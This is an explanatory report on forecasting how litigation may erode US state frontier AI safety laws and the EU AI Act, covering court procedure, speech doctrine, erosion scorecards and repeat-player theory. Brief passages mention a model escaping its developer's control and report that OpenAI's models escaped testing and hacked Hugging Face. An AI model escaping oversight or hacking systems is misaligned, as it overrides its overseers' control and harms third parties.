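# Forecasting the erosion of AI rules through repeated litigation

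## How technology rules are challenged in court

In the United States, technology companies and their trade associations often ask courts to block laws they object to. A court may strike down the law, leave it in place, or narrow the duty it imposes. The state may also settle for a smaller penalty, or a long case may leave the law unenforced for three years. Erosion is a lasting loss of a rule's scope, force or enforcement after enactment, whether or not anyone repeals the text. Forecasting erosion means estimating, before the courts have finished, how much of a rule will still bind companies some years later.

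AI safety rules are new and courts have said little about them, so a forecaster has to rely on what happened to older technology rules. It also helps to know some court procedure, because a rule can lose force at several points in a lawsuit. Suppose, for example, that a state legislature passes an act in June that requires every large AI developer to publish a safety plan on its website and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The duty begins on January 1. One developer thinks the plan would expose trade secrets and force it to take public positions it doesn't want to take, so it hires lawyers.

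### From enactment to a final ruling

The developer can sue before January without first breaking the law. To sue in federal court, it needs standing, which means it must show a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Before a law takes effect, a credible threat of enforcement is normally enough, and this developer faces one because the act plainly covers it and it must already spend money to prepare. A startup too small for the act to reach would probably lack standing. A trade association can sue on behalf of members who would have standing themselves. If the judge finds no standing, the case ends without a ruling on whether the law is valid. The duty then starts on time, and someone with a better claim of injury can bring a new challenge.

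The developer also has to choose between a facial challenge, which claims that the law is invalid in general, and an as-applied challenge, which claims only that the law is invalid as applied to the developer. The Congressional Research Service, in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, notes that the distinction is not always clear, and that the Supreme Court distinguishes them mainly by how far the remedy reaches, so a plaintiff who wants relief for people outside the case has to meet the standard for a facial challenge.

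The standard for a facial challenge is hard to meet. Since *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the general rule has been that the challenger must show there are no circumstances in which the law would be valid. For speech laws, the overbreadth doctrine sets a lower bar, and a court may strike down a law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. Even that is difficult to show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a trade association brought facial challenges to Florida's and Texas's social media laws, and the Supreme Court sent both cases back because nobody had examined the full range of what the laws covered. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, calls this "a dizzying burden". For the safety plan, a facial challenger would have to list everything the act makes a developer write, from how it guards its model weights (the numerical parameters of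 a trained model) to which dangers it counts as catastrophic, and show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. An as-applied challenger needs to win only on its own plan, but other developers would still have to comply after that win.

A full case can take years and the duty starts in January, so the developer immediately asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement of a law while the case is being decided. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the developer must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor granting it. In speech cases, the decision depends mostly on the likelihood of winning, because courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable.

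The motion for a preliminary injunction may matter more to the developer than the final judgment, because a published plan stays public whatever a court decides later. If the judge grants the injunction, the developer publishes nothing while the case lasts, and the act remains law but has no force against that company. If the judge refuses, the duty begins on schedule and the developer must comply or risk penalties. The suit still continues, because the refusal reflects only the judge's prediction about who will win.

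In June 2025, the Supreme Court held that federal judges may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the parties to the case complete relief, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025). The case concerned a presidential order, but the holding rests on the 1789 statute that gives federal courts the power to issue injunctions, so it probably limits orders against state laws too. An injunction for one developer would then leave its rivals bound by the law, which is a good reason to sue through a trade association that the rivals also belong to.

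Either side can appeal the injunction ruling immediately. The appeal can affect more than the one company, because a federal appeals court's reading of the law binds every federal trial court in its region. If the developer wins the appeal, other plaintiffs in the region can use the decision against similar laws. If it loses, the act stays in force and the state gains a precedent, though often a narrow one, since the court may hold only that the trial judge acted within his or her discretion. California, New York and Illinois are in three different federal circuits, so a single appeal cannot settle the matter for all of them.

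*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued as the law took effect. In March 2026 a judge denied a preliminary injunction, so the law stayed in effect, but warned that the company might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" once the case had developed further. xAI appealed the denial.

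The judge issues the final ruling after both sides have submitted their evidence. If the developer wins a facial challenge, the judge permanently bars the state from enforcing the duty against the developer, and any other company can cite the judgment in its own suit. The judge may also strike down only part of the act and leave the rest in force, which is known as severability. For example, a duty to describe cybersecurity practices could survive while the duty to rank catastrophic risks is struck down. If the state wins outright, the act stands, but the developer can appeal again and may later bring an as-applied challenge based on new facts. Other developers can also file their own suits because they were not parties to the case.

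### The three tests for compelled speech

A safety plan consists of words, so the developer would probably argue mainly that the state is compelling it to speak. Judges have three tests for laws that compel speech, which Sokhansanj and Arnold list in order of severity.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest of the three tests for a law to pass. The government must show that the law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests", and few laws pass. The Central Hudson test is intermediate and applies to laws on commercial speech. The government's interest must be substantial, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary. Zauderer review is the most lenient and applies to compelled commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. The disclosure need only be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome, and most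 disclosure laws reviewed under this test survive.

A judge could uphold or strike down the same safety plan requirement depending on whether they regard the plan as commercial speech and its contents as purely factual. Courts have been changing what counts as each.

### Statutes, agency rules and penalties

The imagined developer challenged a state statute, so it had to argue that the statute was unconstitutional or that federal law preempted (displaced) it. A judge cannot strike down a statute for being unwise or badly reasoned. But legislatures often write short statutes and leave agencies to fill in the details, and an agency's rule can be challenged on more grounds. A company can argue that the agency exceeded its power under the statute, skipped a required procedure, or failed to give good reasons.

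The remedy also differs. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs federal agencies, requires courts to "hold unlawful and set aside" improper agency action. Courts have historically read those words as allowing vacatur, which cancels a rule for everyone, as Arnold & Porter note in *Challenging Federal Government Actions After Trump v. CASA* (2025). The underlying statute survives and the agency can write a new rule, but that takes time, and the new rule can also be challenged in court. The federal government disputes that the Act allows vacatur. The solicitor general told the Supreme Court in 2022 that judges may set a rule aside only for the parties before them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). The CASA decision left the question open. Some observers expected plaintiffs to sue under the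 Act for the broad relief that injunctions no longer give, the Congressional Research Service reports in *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA*.

Agency rules have also lost a legal protection. From 1984, federal courts followed a doctrine called Chevron deference. If a statute was silent or ambiguous on a question, judges had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if they would have read the statute differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the observers aboard their boats. The lower courts found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency, but the U.S. Supreme Court overruled Chevron and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means.

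Judges may still find an agency's reading of a statute persuasive, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and earlier decisions that upheld particular rules still stand. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out that courts also still defer to agencies on findings of fact and on many discretionary choices. But it has become riskier for a federal agency to base a rule on vague statutory wording. That risk would matter for the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill now in the House of Representatives, under which the Federal Trade Commission would set the disclosure requirements.

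A company can also challenge a penalty instead of the statute or the rules. It waits until the attorney general sues over a specific violation, then argues that the duty does not cover what it did, that the penalty is too high, or that the law is unconstitutional as applied to it. A win formally cancels only that penalty, but if the court read the duty narrowly, every other company can rely on that reading. If the company loses, it pays the penalty, which under current state laws is small for firms of this size.

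### The AI safety duties at stake

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls California's SB 53, signed on September 29, 2025, the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The law applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their safeguards and their security for model weights. They must also publish a report with each new model, summarize for the state their assessments of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents. Employees who work on these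 risks get whistleblower protection.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. California requires developers to write a framework and penalizes them if they break it, but does not specify how safe a model must be.

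New York's RAISE Act now follows the same template. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, weakening the law before it took effect. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services power to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Those rules could be challenged separately, though normally in New York's own courts, where neither the federal Administrative Procedure Act nor Loper Bright applies.

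Illinois went further with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The law firm Akerman estimates that the act covers perhaps a dozen companies and doubts that courts will seriously engage with it before the middle of 2027. The ownership filing and whistleblower rules take effect a year before the framework and audit requirements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

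Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the European Union's AI Act with the California and New York laws, as rules that make developers assess and disclose how they manage risk. The Act covers more models, because it presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold (DLA Piper, 2025). Providers of those models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (The Next Web, August 2026). A company would ask the EU's own courts, where the American speech tests do not apply, to annul a Commission decision or to cancel or reduce a fine.

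| Law | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Yearly independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
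| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties in force since August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Without undue delay | No | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

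In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

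## What counts as erosion, and how to write a forecast question

Two forecasters can disagree about whether SB 53 will last and both turn out to be right, because one is thinking of repeal and the other of whether any company ever pays a penalty. So before estimating a probability, a forecaster has to specify what would count as a loss, how large it must be, and by what date it must happen.

### Five measures of a rule's force

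*Regulation and its metrics* (Radaelli and Rangoni, 2025) compares several ways to measure regulation. Some researchers have counted pages of federal rules, which is crude because a single page can contain a strict ban. A more careful method, from the political scientist Christoph Knill and colleagues, tracks how strict a policy is and how widely it applies. A later version also measures whether the government has the staff, money and procedures to carry the policy out. Radaelli and Rangoni point out that this method can detect small reductions, which are more common than termination and harder to see.

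A scorecard for litigation can use those three measures and add two that lawsuits affect directly:

- Who is covered: the number of companies that must obey.
- What the duty requires: the least a company can do and still comply.
- How the rule is enforced: who may sue, with what resources, and what they must do first.
- What penalties can be collected: the most a court would really award, which may be far below what the statute seems to allow.
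- How long the rule was out of force: the number of days on which the state could not enforce it.

Suppose the imagined safety-plan act covers ten developers. In the act's second year, one developer challenges it and loses, but the court upholds it only by reading "safety plan" to mean a general description of the company's approach. Another developer sues over a penalty, and the attorney general settles by promising not to take any developer to court over a breach until it has had 90 days to fix it. In a third case, a judge decides that a breach lasting 100 days counts as one violation, not 100.

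| Measure | At enactment | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | 10 developers | 10 developers |
| What the duty requires | A detailed plan with test results | A general description |
| How the rule is enforced | The attorney general can sue at once | The attorney general must wait 90 days |
| Maximum penalty for a 100-day breach | $100 million | $1 million |
| Days out of force | 0 | 0 |

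Three of the five measures have fallen, although the legislature hasn't amended the act. The penalty dispute is realistic because SB 53's penalty section (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) sets a maximum of $1 million "per violation" but doesn't specify how to count violations when a breach lasts for months.

It is better to report the five measures separately, with a threshold for each, than to average them into one score, because the weights in an average would be arbitrary. If nobody can enforce a duty, for example, it hardly matters that it still covers ten companies.

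The comparison should start from the law as enacted. A California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists several cuts made to the bill before it passed, including a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Those cuts were part of the bargaining over the bill, so they are not erosion. For New York's RAISE Act, the sensible baseline is the final version the governor signed in March 2026, including its lower penalties.

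Gaps that existed from the start don't count as erosion either, because the law never covered those events. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack by OpenAI's models. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident", in the text that AGORA reproduces, mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm.

The measures can also rise. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). If a law became narrower in one place and stricter in another, a forecaster who asked only about losses would miss the second change.

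Coverage can shrink without any legal event. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, those models fall outside SB 53. The statute partly addresses this problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend updates. This shrinkage belongs on the scorecard, though litigation didn't cause it.

### Five routes to a loss

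A rule can lose force through a court ruling, a narrowing interpretation, a settlement or promise not to enforce it, a legislature's decision to weaken or repeal it, or a higher law that overrides it. These routes leave different evidence, and some are much easier to miss than others.

A court ruling is the most visible form of erosion, but a law that a court "strikes down" stays in the code. *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* (Mitchell 2018) argues that a court can only decline to enforce a statute and stop officials from enforcing it, and that the statute remains law until the legislature repeals it. Judge Costa made the same point in a majority opinion quoted in Reason, citing Jim Crow segregation laws that are still on the books. The law professor Wasserman adds that a judgment prohibits enforcement only against the parties to the case. If one developer out of ten wins, the scorecard should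 therefore show the other nine as still covered, though a binding appeals decision may make it pointless for the state to sue them.

Mitchell also argues that if a higher court lifts an injunction, officials can penalize violations committed while the injunction was in force, unless the violator has a defense such as an expired time limit. A cautious developer might therefore keep publishing its safety plan even after winning an injunction. Yeomans (2023), in *The Enduring Protection of Prospective Relief*, objects that this theory lets a state keep deterring constitutionally protected conduct after a court has blocked the law. A clause in Texas's Heartbeat Act, an abortion law, applied the theory. Whoever is right, the fifth measure should count the days on which the state could not enforce the rule and exclude voluntary compliance.

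A narrowing interpretation is easy to miss because the state often wins the case. The headline is that the court upheld the law, even though the court interpreted it to require less than people had thought. An agency can similarly narrow a rule by publishing guidance.

Through a settlement or a promise, an official can agree not to enforce some or all of the duty, often without any published opinion. The promise may last only as long as the official stays in office. Mitchell compares injunctions to presidential orders not to enforce a law. When President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, he directed the Justice Department not to enforce a provision that restricted abortion-related speech online, which he considered unconstitutional. The provision remained law, and a later president could have reversed the order.

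Legislative retreat occurs when a legislature narrows, delays or repeals a law while a challenge is pending or threatened. It is easy to observe because the law's text changes, but the reason for the change may be hard to establish.

Displacement by higher law happens when federal law preempts a state rule. Its effect on the scorecard depends mainly on what replaces that rule. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard, but only if that standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Switching to such a standard would leave the reporting duty about as strong as before. A federal law that barred states from regulating AI developers without imposing any duty in its place would eliminate the reporting duty.

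### Deciding what litigation caused

Erosion counts as caused by litigation if it results from a court ruling, or from a narrowing interpretation or settlement that comes out of a filed case. If an agency narrows its own rule with no suit pending or threatened, that is a policy change and does not count. Displacement counts if a court finds that existing federal law preempts the state rule, but not if Congress passes a new law, even if the companies that sued also lobbied for it.

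Legislative retreat is the hardest case to classify because a legislature may act for several reasons at once, such as a pending lawsuit, the governor's worries about jobs, and an approaching election. Colorado legislators, for example, replaced the state's AI Act under several pressures. It would be reasonable to call a retreat litigation-caused only if a document connects it to the suit, such as a bill analysis that cites the suit or an agreement in which the challenger drops its case. If a suit was pending but the documents also give other reasons, the loss is mixed.

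The forecaster can then give two rates. If 20 of 100 comparable rules lost force because of litigation and another 10 lost force from a mix of causes, the narrow rate is 20 percent and the broad rate is 30 percent. Readers can see from the difference how much the result depends on judgments about motive. A rule that loses force by several routes should count only once, from the date of the first event that changed what companies had to do.

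### Writing a question that can be resolved

"Will SB 53 be weakened?" has no definite answer, because "weakened" could mean a two-week injunction for one company or the repeal of the whole act. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a similar example, "Will Waymo expand to London?", where "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger.

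The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, recommend a test devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question needs more work if a clairvoyant who could see the future perfectly still couldn't tell whether the answer was yes. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between two people on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured animal product by the end of 2021. They eventually needed an arbiter to decide what the words meant.

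A better question about SB 53 would be:

> Before January 1, 2030 (Pacific time), will court orders bar California's attorney general from enforcing the duty to publish a frontier AI framework, in Business and Professions Code section 22757.12(a), against at least one large frontier developer for 180 or more consecutive days?

The question's fine print has to cover edge cases. Preliminary and permanent injunctions from state or federal courts both count. If an appeals court suspends the order, the count of days stops, and it restarts from zero if the order is reinstated. An order that blocks only some of the framework's ten topics does not count. If the legislature renumbers the section, the question still applies to the duty under its new number. If the legislature repeals the duty before the 180 days are up, the answer is no, and a separate question about legislative retreat covers the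 repeal.

The court's docket is the source for resolving the question, with the attorney general's published statements as a fallback. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* warns against questions that depend on someone choosing particular words, so the resolution shouldn't depend on whether a newspaper calls the law "gutted". An official announcement like the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also can't replace a comparison of the code before and after the change.

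A forecast question may have to be annulled if its source doesn't provide the data needed to resolve it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put Metaculus's historical rate of annulled questions at about 8 percent. They estimate a rate of about 4 percent for their own automated system, based on checking 100 questions by hand. Three of the 100 needed annulment because data were unavailable. Two named sources that didn't publish the required figures, and a US government shutdown halted data collection for the third. The state's annual report on safety incidents under SB 53 would be a poor source for any question about a particular company, because the statute requires its information to be anonymized and aggregated.

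The question above covers only one route and mainly one measure. Metaculus suggests splitting a broad topic into several specific questions, and the scorecard shows where to split it.

| Measure | Question about SB 53, before January 1, 2030 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Will an amendment raise the computing or revenue threshold? | State code |
| What the duty requires | Will an amendment or appeals ruling remove any of the ten framework topics? | State code; court opinions |
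| How the rule is enforced | Will the attorney general agree in writing not to enforce an SB 53 duty against a large developer? | Court docket; published agreements |
| What penalties can be collected | Will the maximum fall below $1 million per violation, or will an appeals court treat a months-long breach as one violation? | State code; court opinions |
| How long the rule was out of force | Will court orders block the publishing duty for 180 consecutive days? | Court docket |

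Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the common failures. If the second question asked whether the statute will list fewer than ten topics, a legislator who merged two of them into one paragraph for tidiness could make it resolve yes.

A question about whether California has enforced SB 53 should require a complaint that pleads a violation of SB 53 by section number, because the attorney general can also sue AI developers under other laws. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

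The New York and Illinois laws are similar enough that the same questions can be used, with different section numbers and dates. Using the same thresholds for all three states would make the results comparable.

### Erosion and legitimate correction

Someone who believes that a blocked rule violated free speech may object to the word "erosion" because it implies that the rule deserved to survive. In 1879 the Supreme Court wrote that an unconstitutional law "is void, and is as no law", a line that Mitchell quotes as an example of the view he opposes. If the Court was right, the state never had a valid rule to lose, and the company only regained a freedom it was always entitled to.

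Mitchell's reply, that the statute still exists, doesn't really answer this, because a rule can remain in the code even if the state had no right to impose it. But a forecast doesn't have to settle whether the state had that right. The scorecard measures erosion as a change in what companies must do and what happens if they don't. A legitimate correction is a loss that removes something the state had no power to impose. The same event can be both, and this doesn't change the measurements.

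A strong constitutional objection is still a reason to expect the law to lose in court, but it isn't part of the outcome being forecast. A civil liberties group and an AI safety group could both put the chance of an injunction at 40 percent, for the same legal reasons, even if one hopes for it and the other dreads it. Neutral wording such as "bar enforcement" helps because it describes what a court does, whereas "gut the law" and "restore free speech" each take a side.

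Forecasters can decide afterwards whether a loss was erosion or a correction, and how the rule was lost is a useful guide. A final ruling that a duty violates the First Amendment, after both sides have presented their evidence, is good evidence of a correction. A preliminary injunction is weaker evidence because it reflects a prediction about the final ruling. If a state settles because it can't afford five years of appeals, it has given up the rule without any court finding it unlawful. Some cases involve both kinds of loss, which need to be classified separately. For example, a court might correct a law by blocking a requirement to state opinions about risk, and the attorney general might then erode it by quietly ceasing to enforce the factual disclosures as well.

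A court can later overrule even a final ruling. In 1918 the Supreme Court blocked a federal law against shipping goods made with child labor across state lines, because it found that Congress had exceeded its powers. In 1941 it overruled that decision. A forecaster scoring the child labor law would have recorded the same loss before and after 1941, changing only the note on whether the loss was a correction.

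## Why firms that sue repeatedly gain an advantage

A large AI developer that goes to court over its safety plan in California may well fight a similar case in New York or Illinois a year later. It wants to win the California case, but it also wants a favorable interpretation of the law, which the next judge may follow. A party that expects to be in court only once has no reason to consider later cases. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that this difference gradually shifts the law in favor of parties that litigate often, even if judges treat everyone alike.

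### Choosing which cases become precedent

Galanter called a party that expects many similar cases a "repeat player" and a party with a single case a "one-shotter". An insurance company is a repeat player, and a person injured in a car accident is usually a one-shotter. The ideal repeat player also has little at stake in any one case and enough money to pursue its long-run interests. It gains an advantage by employing specialists, reusing its research and getting to know the court staff. It can also take gambles that would ruin a one-shotter, because its wins and losses average out over many cases.

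His argument about precedent starts from the fact that most cases settle, because courts can't try them all. A settlement normally sets no precedent, so a repeat player can pay to settle the cases likely to produce a bad ruling and fight the ones likely to produce a good one. The one-shotter usually takes the money, since it doesn't expect to return to court and benefit from a precedent. Over time, appeals courts mostly hear cases that suit the repeat player, and the precedents they set tend to favor it.

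Suppose a firm expects 50 later cases, and a favorable ruling now would save it $2 million in each. The ruling is worth $100 million to the firm, or about $77 million today if the savings arrive evenly over ten years and are discounted at 5 percent a year. Its opponent has only the present case, so it gains just $2 million from winning. If better legal research would raise a side's chance of winning by five percentage points, the firm can justify spending up to $5 million on it and the opponent only $100,000. If the facts favor the opponent, the firm can offer more than the full $2 million to settle and still be far better off than if it lost.

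Galanter took an example from Stewart Macaulay's study of car manufacturers and the dealers whose franchises they had canceled. The manufacturers could afford to put $40,000 of lawyers' time into a case they could have settled for $10,000, because they wanted rulings to guide their future conduct. They could settle cases in which the facts favored the dealer and appeal the others.

He also thought that experienced parties could tell which rules would matter in practice, and could accept a symbolic defeat in exchange for a real gain. An AI developer might, for example, accept the duty to publish a safety plan and spend its legal budget contesting how courts count violations.

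Galanter presented this as conjecture, and he noted that companies don't always behave rationally. An insurance company may fight a large claim it should settle, because the manager responsible fears being blamed for the payout.

### Who wins in practice

Later researchers tested part of the theory by counting who wins appeals. Appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review, so a party that mostly defends earlier wins will look stronger than it is. Researchers correct for this with a measure called net advantage, which is a party's success rate when it appeals minus its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it. A firm that wins 45 percent of its own appeals, and whose opponents win 35 percent of their appeals against it, has a net advantage of 10 points.

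For *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (1987), Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues sampled 5,904 decisions by 16 state supreme courts, taken from every fifth year between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties won 42.0 percent of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8 percent of theirs, so the net advantage was only 5.2 points. City and state governments did best, with an advantage of 6.9 points over business organizations.

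The gaps were wider in federal appeals courts. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) is based on a random sample of published decisions from 1925 to 1988. Businesses had an advantage of 6.3 points over individuals, and state and local governments had one of 21.2 points over businesses. The stronger side still did better after the researchers accounted for the judges' party.

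The US Supreme Court seems to be an exception. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* (Sheehan, Mishler and Songer, 1992) compared ten categories of litigants there and found that those with more resources were not consistently more successful. According to Songer and colleagues, success depended more on whether the Court was liberal or conservative at the time.

Better lawyers explain part of the advantage in the federal appeals courts. For *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016) interviewed 60 judges and looked up the records of the lawyers who argued before them. The median lawyer for the federal government had appeared in 19 earlier federal appeals, compared with 5 for the median lawyer for a large corporation. But state attorneys general defend the AI safety laws, and their lawyers may have less experience.

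These results make it hard to apply the $100 million example directly to a suit against a state. Galanter classed disputes between regulators and regulated industries as contests between two repeat players. California's attorney general also expects to be back in court, and a ruling against the state on compelled speech could endanger many of its other disclosure laws. The state may therefore value the precedent as much as the developer does.

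A state defending a law can't choose its cases as freely as a company can. The challenger decides when to sue and on what facts, and the state often has little to offer in a settlement except a weaker law. Galanter reported that the solicitor general, the federal government's top appellate lawyer, appealed only about a tenth of the defeats he could have taken to the Supreme Court, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. If a court strikes down a state's main AI safety law, the state can hardly be that selective about appealing.

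The studies also leave the most important part of Galanter's theory untested. They counted wins and losses, and Wheeler and colleagues say their count ignored cases in which the losing side persuaded the court to rule narrowly. The imagined developer that lost its challenge but got a weaker reading of "safety plan" would count as a loser in their data.

### The arithmetic of repeated challenges

Suppose twelve companies challenge a law, each has a 10 percent chance of winning, and the results are independent. The chance that all twelve lose is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent, so the chance that at least one wins is about 72 percent, even though each suit on its own would probably fail.

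Independence is a strong assumption, however. If all twelve suits depend on whether a safety plan counts as commercial speech, and every court would answer that question the same way, the chance of at least one win stays at 10 percent. Most real sets of lawsuits fall between this case and full independence. Forecasters can roughly adjust for this by counting separate legal questions instead of lawsuits.

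| Separate legal questions among twelve suits | Chance of at least one win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 12 | 72% |

Every row averages 1.2 wins, but the wins are distributed differently. With twelve separate questions, at least one company is likely to win, but the rulings will probably free only one or two companies. With one shared question, there is a 90 percent chance that every suit fails and a 10 percent chance that every suit succeeds. Treating suits that share a question as independent would therefore overstate the chance that some company wins and understate the chance that the duty stops binding almost everyone.

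Suits over AI laws could raise different questions, such as free speech and preemption, and courts in different federal circuits may answer the same question differently. Both possibilities would move the estimate toward the bottom of the table. But once an appeals court issues a binding decision, later results in that circuit depend on it.

A loss also makes the next challenge less promising. Suppose a law has a one-in-five chance of containing a serious constitutional flaw, and challengers win half of all suits against flawed laws and none against sound ones. The first suit has a 10 percent chance of success. If it fails, the law is more likely to be sound, and the next suit's chance falls to 5.6 percent. After three losses, it is 1.5 percent. Even with twelve attempts, the chance of at least one win is about 20 percent.

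Lost suits can also entrench a rule in other ways. A loss on appeal gives the state a precedent, and legislators elsewhere may copy a law that has survived. A careful repeat player would drop a weak case before the appeals court rules. But it can't stop a smaller company with worse facts from pursuing its own appeal, and if that company loses, the precedent also hurts other companies challenging the rule.

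### Choosing the court and the plaintiff

A company with many cases can bring them in the courts most likely to agree with it, and it can stall some cases and push others. It can also try to get lower courts to disagree with each other, which makes a higher court more likely to take up the question. Galanter quotes a description of these tactics, and it fits the AI safety laws well because California, New York and Illinois have similar statutes in three different circuits. A challenger normally has to sue a state's officials in that state, so it can't take California's law to a judge in Texas. But it can choose which state's law to challenge first and then cite a favorable ruling in the other two.

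A developer that doesn't want to be known for fighting a safety law can leave the lawsuit to a trade association. A lawyer for regulated businesses told Parrillo (*Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, 2025) that suing through an association eases companies' worries about damaging their relationship with an agency. But if the government disputes the association's standing, the association must file sworn statements that identify at least one member the rule harms.

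An association also needs enough agreement among its members to sue, and rival firms may want the rule to survive. A developer that already pays for independent audits gains if its competitors have to pay for them too. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before any state required them, so a basic publication duty costs them less than it would cost a newcomer. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. A company that supports a law can vote against an association's lawsuit or file a brief on the state's side. However, research that Parrillo cites suggests that the largest members tend to dominate trade associations, so a few big developers may decide whether an association sues.

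Parrillo's main finding is that some rich industries hardly ever sue over safety rules. He searched court dockets for challenges by regulated industries to federal health and safety agencies, mostly from 2013 to 2021, and compared twelve pairs of agencies and industries. Airlines, drugmakers and carmakers rarely challenged safety restrictions, while coal mines and power companies routinely did.

Companies rarely sued a regulator when they dealt with it so often that they needed its goodwill and its goals also matched the industry's economic interests, usually because it was protecting the industry's own customers. An airline that fights a safety rule, for example, may frighten its passengers. Needing the regulator's goodwill wasn't enough by itself. Coal companies deal constantly with the federal mine safety agency and still sue it, because the agency protects workers, whose injuries cost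 the companies less than losing customers would.

If this pattern holds, AI safety laws seem likely to attract suits, because most victims of a catastrophe would be bystanders and a developer doesn't need an attorney general's approval to release its next model. The nuclear industry gives some reason for doubt, since its regulator also protects bystanders, yet no plant operator individually sued the regulator in the period Parrillo studied. He attributes this to the public's terror of nuclear accidents, which makes the industry's political survival depend on its reputation for safety. If people came to fear AI in the same way, developers might become more reluctant to fight safety laws in public.

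### Delay as a gain in itself

A company can profit from a lawsuit even if it is certain to lose the final ruling. Suppose a duty costs $15 million a year to obey, and a challenge costs $3 million and has a 25 percent chance of winning an injunction that suspends the duty for two years. The injunction would save $30 million, so the expected saving is $7.5 million, which is more than the suit costs.

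The gain depends on stopping enforcement, through an injunction or a state's promise to wait. It shrinks if officials can later penalize violations committed while an injunction was in force, as Mitchell argues they can.

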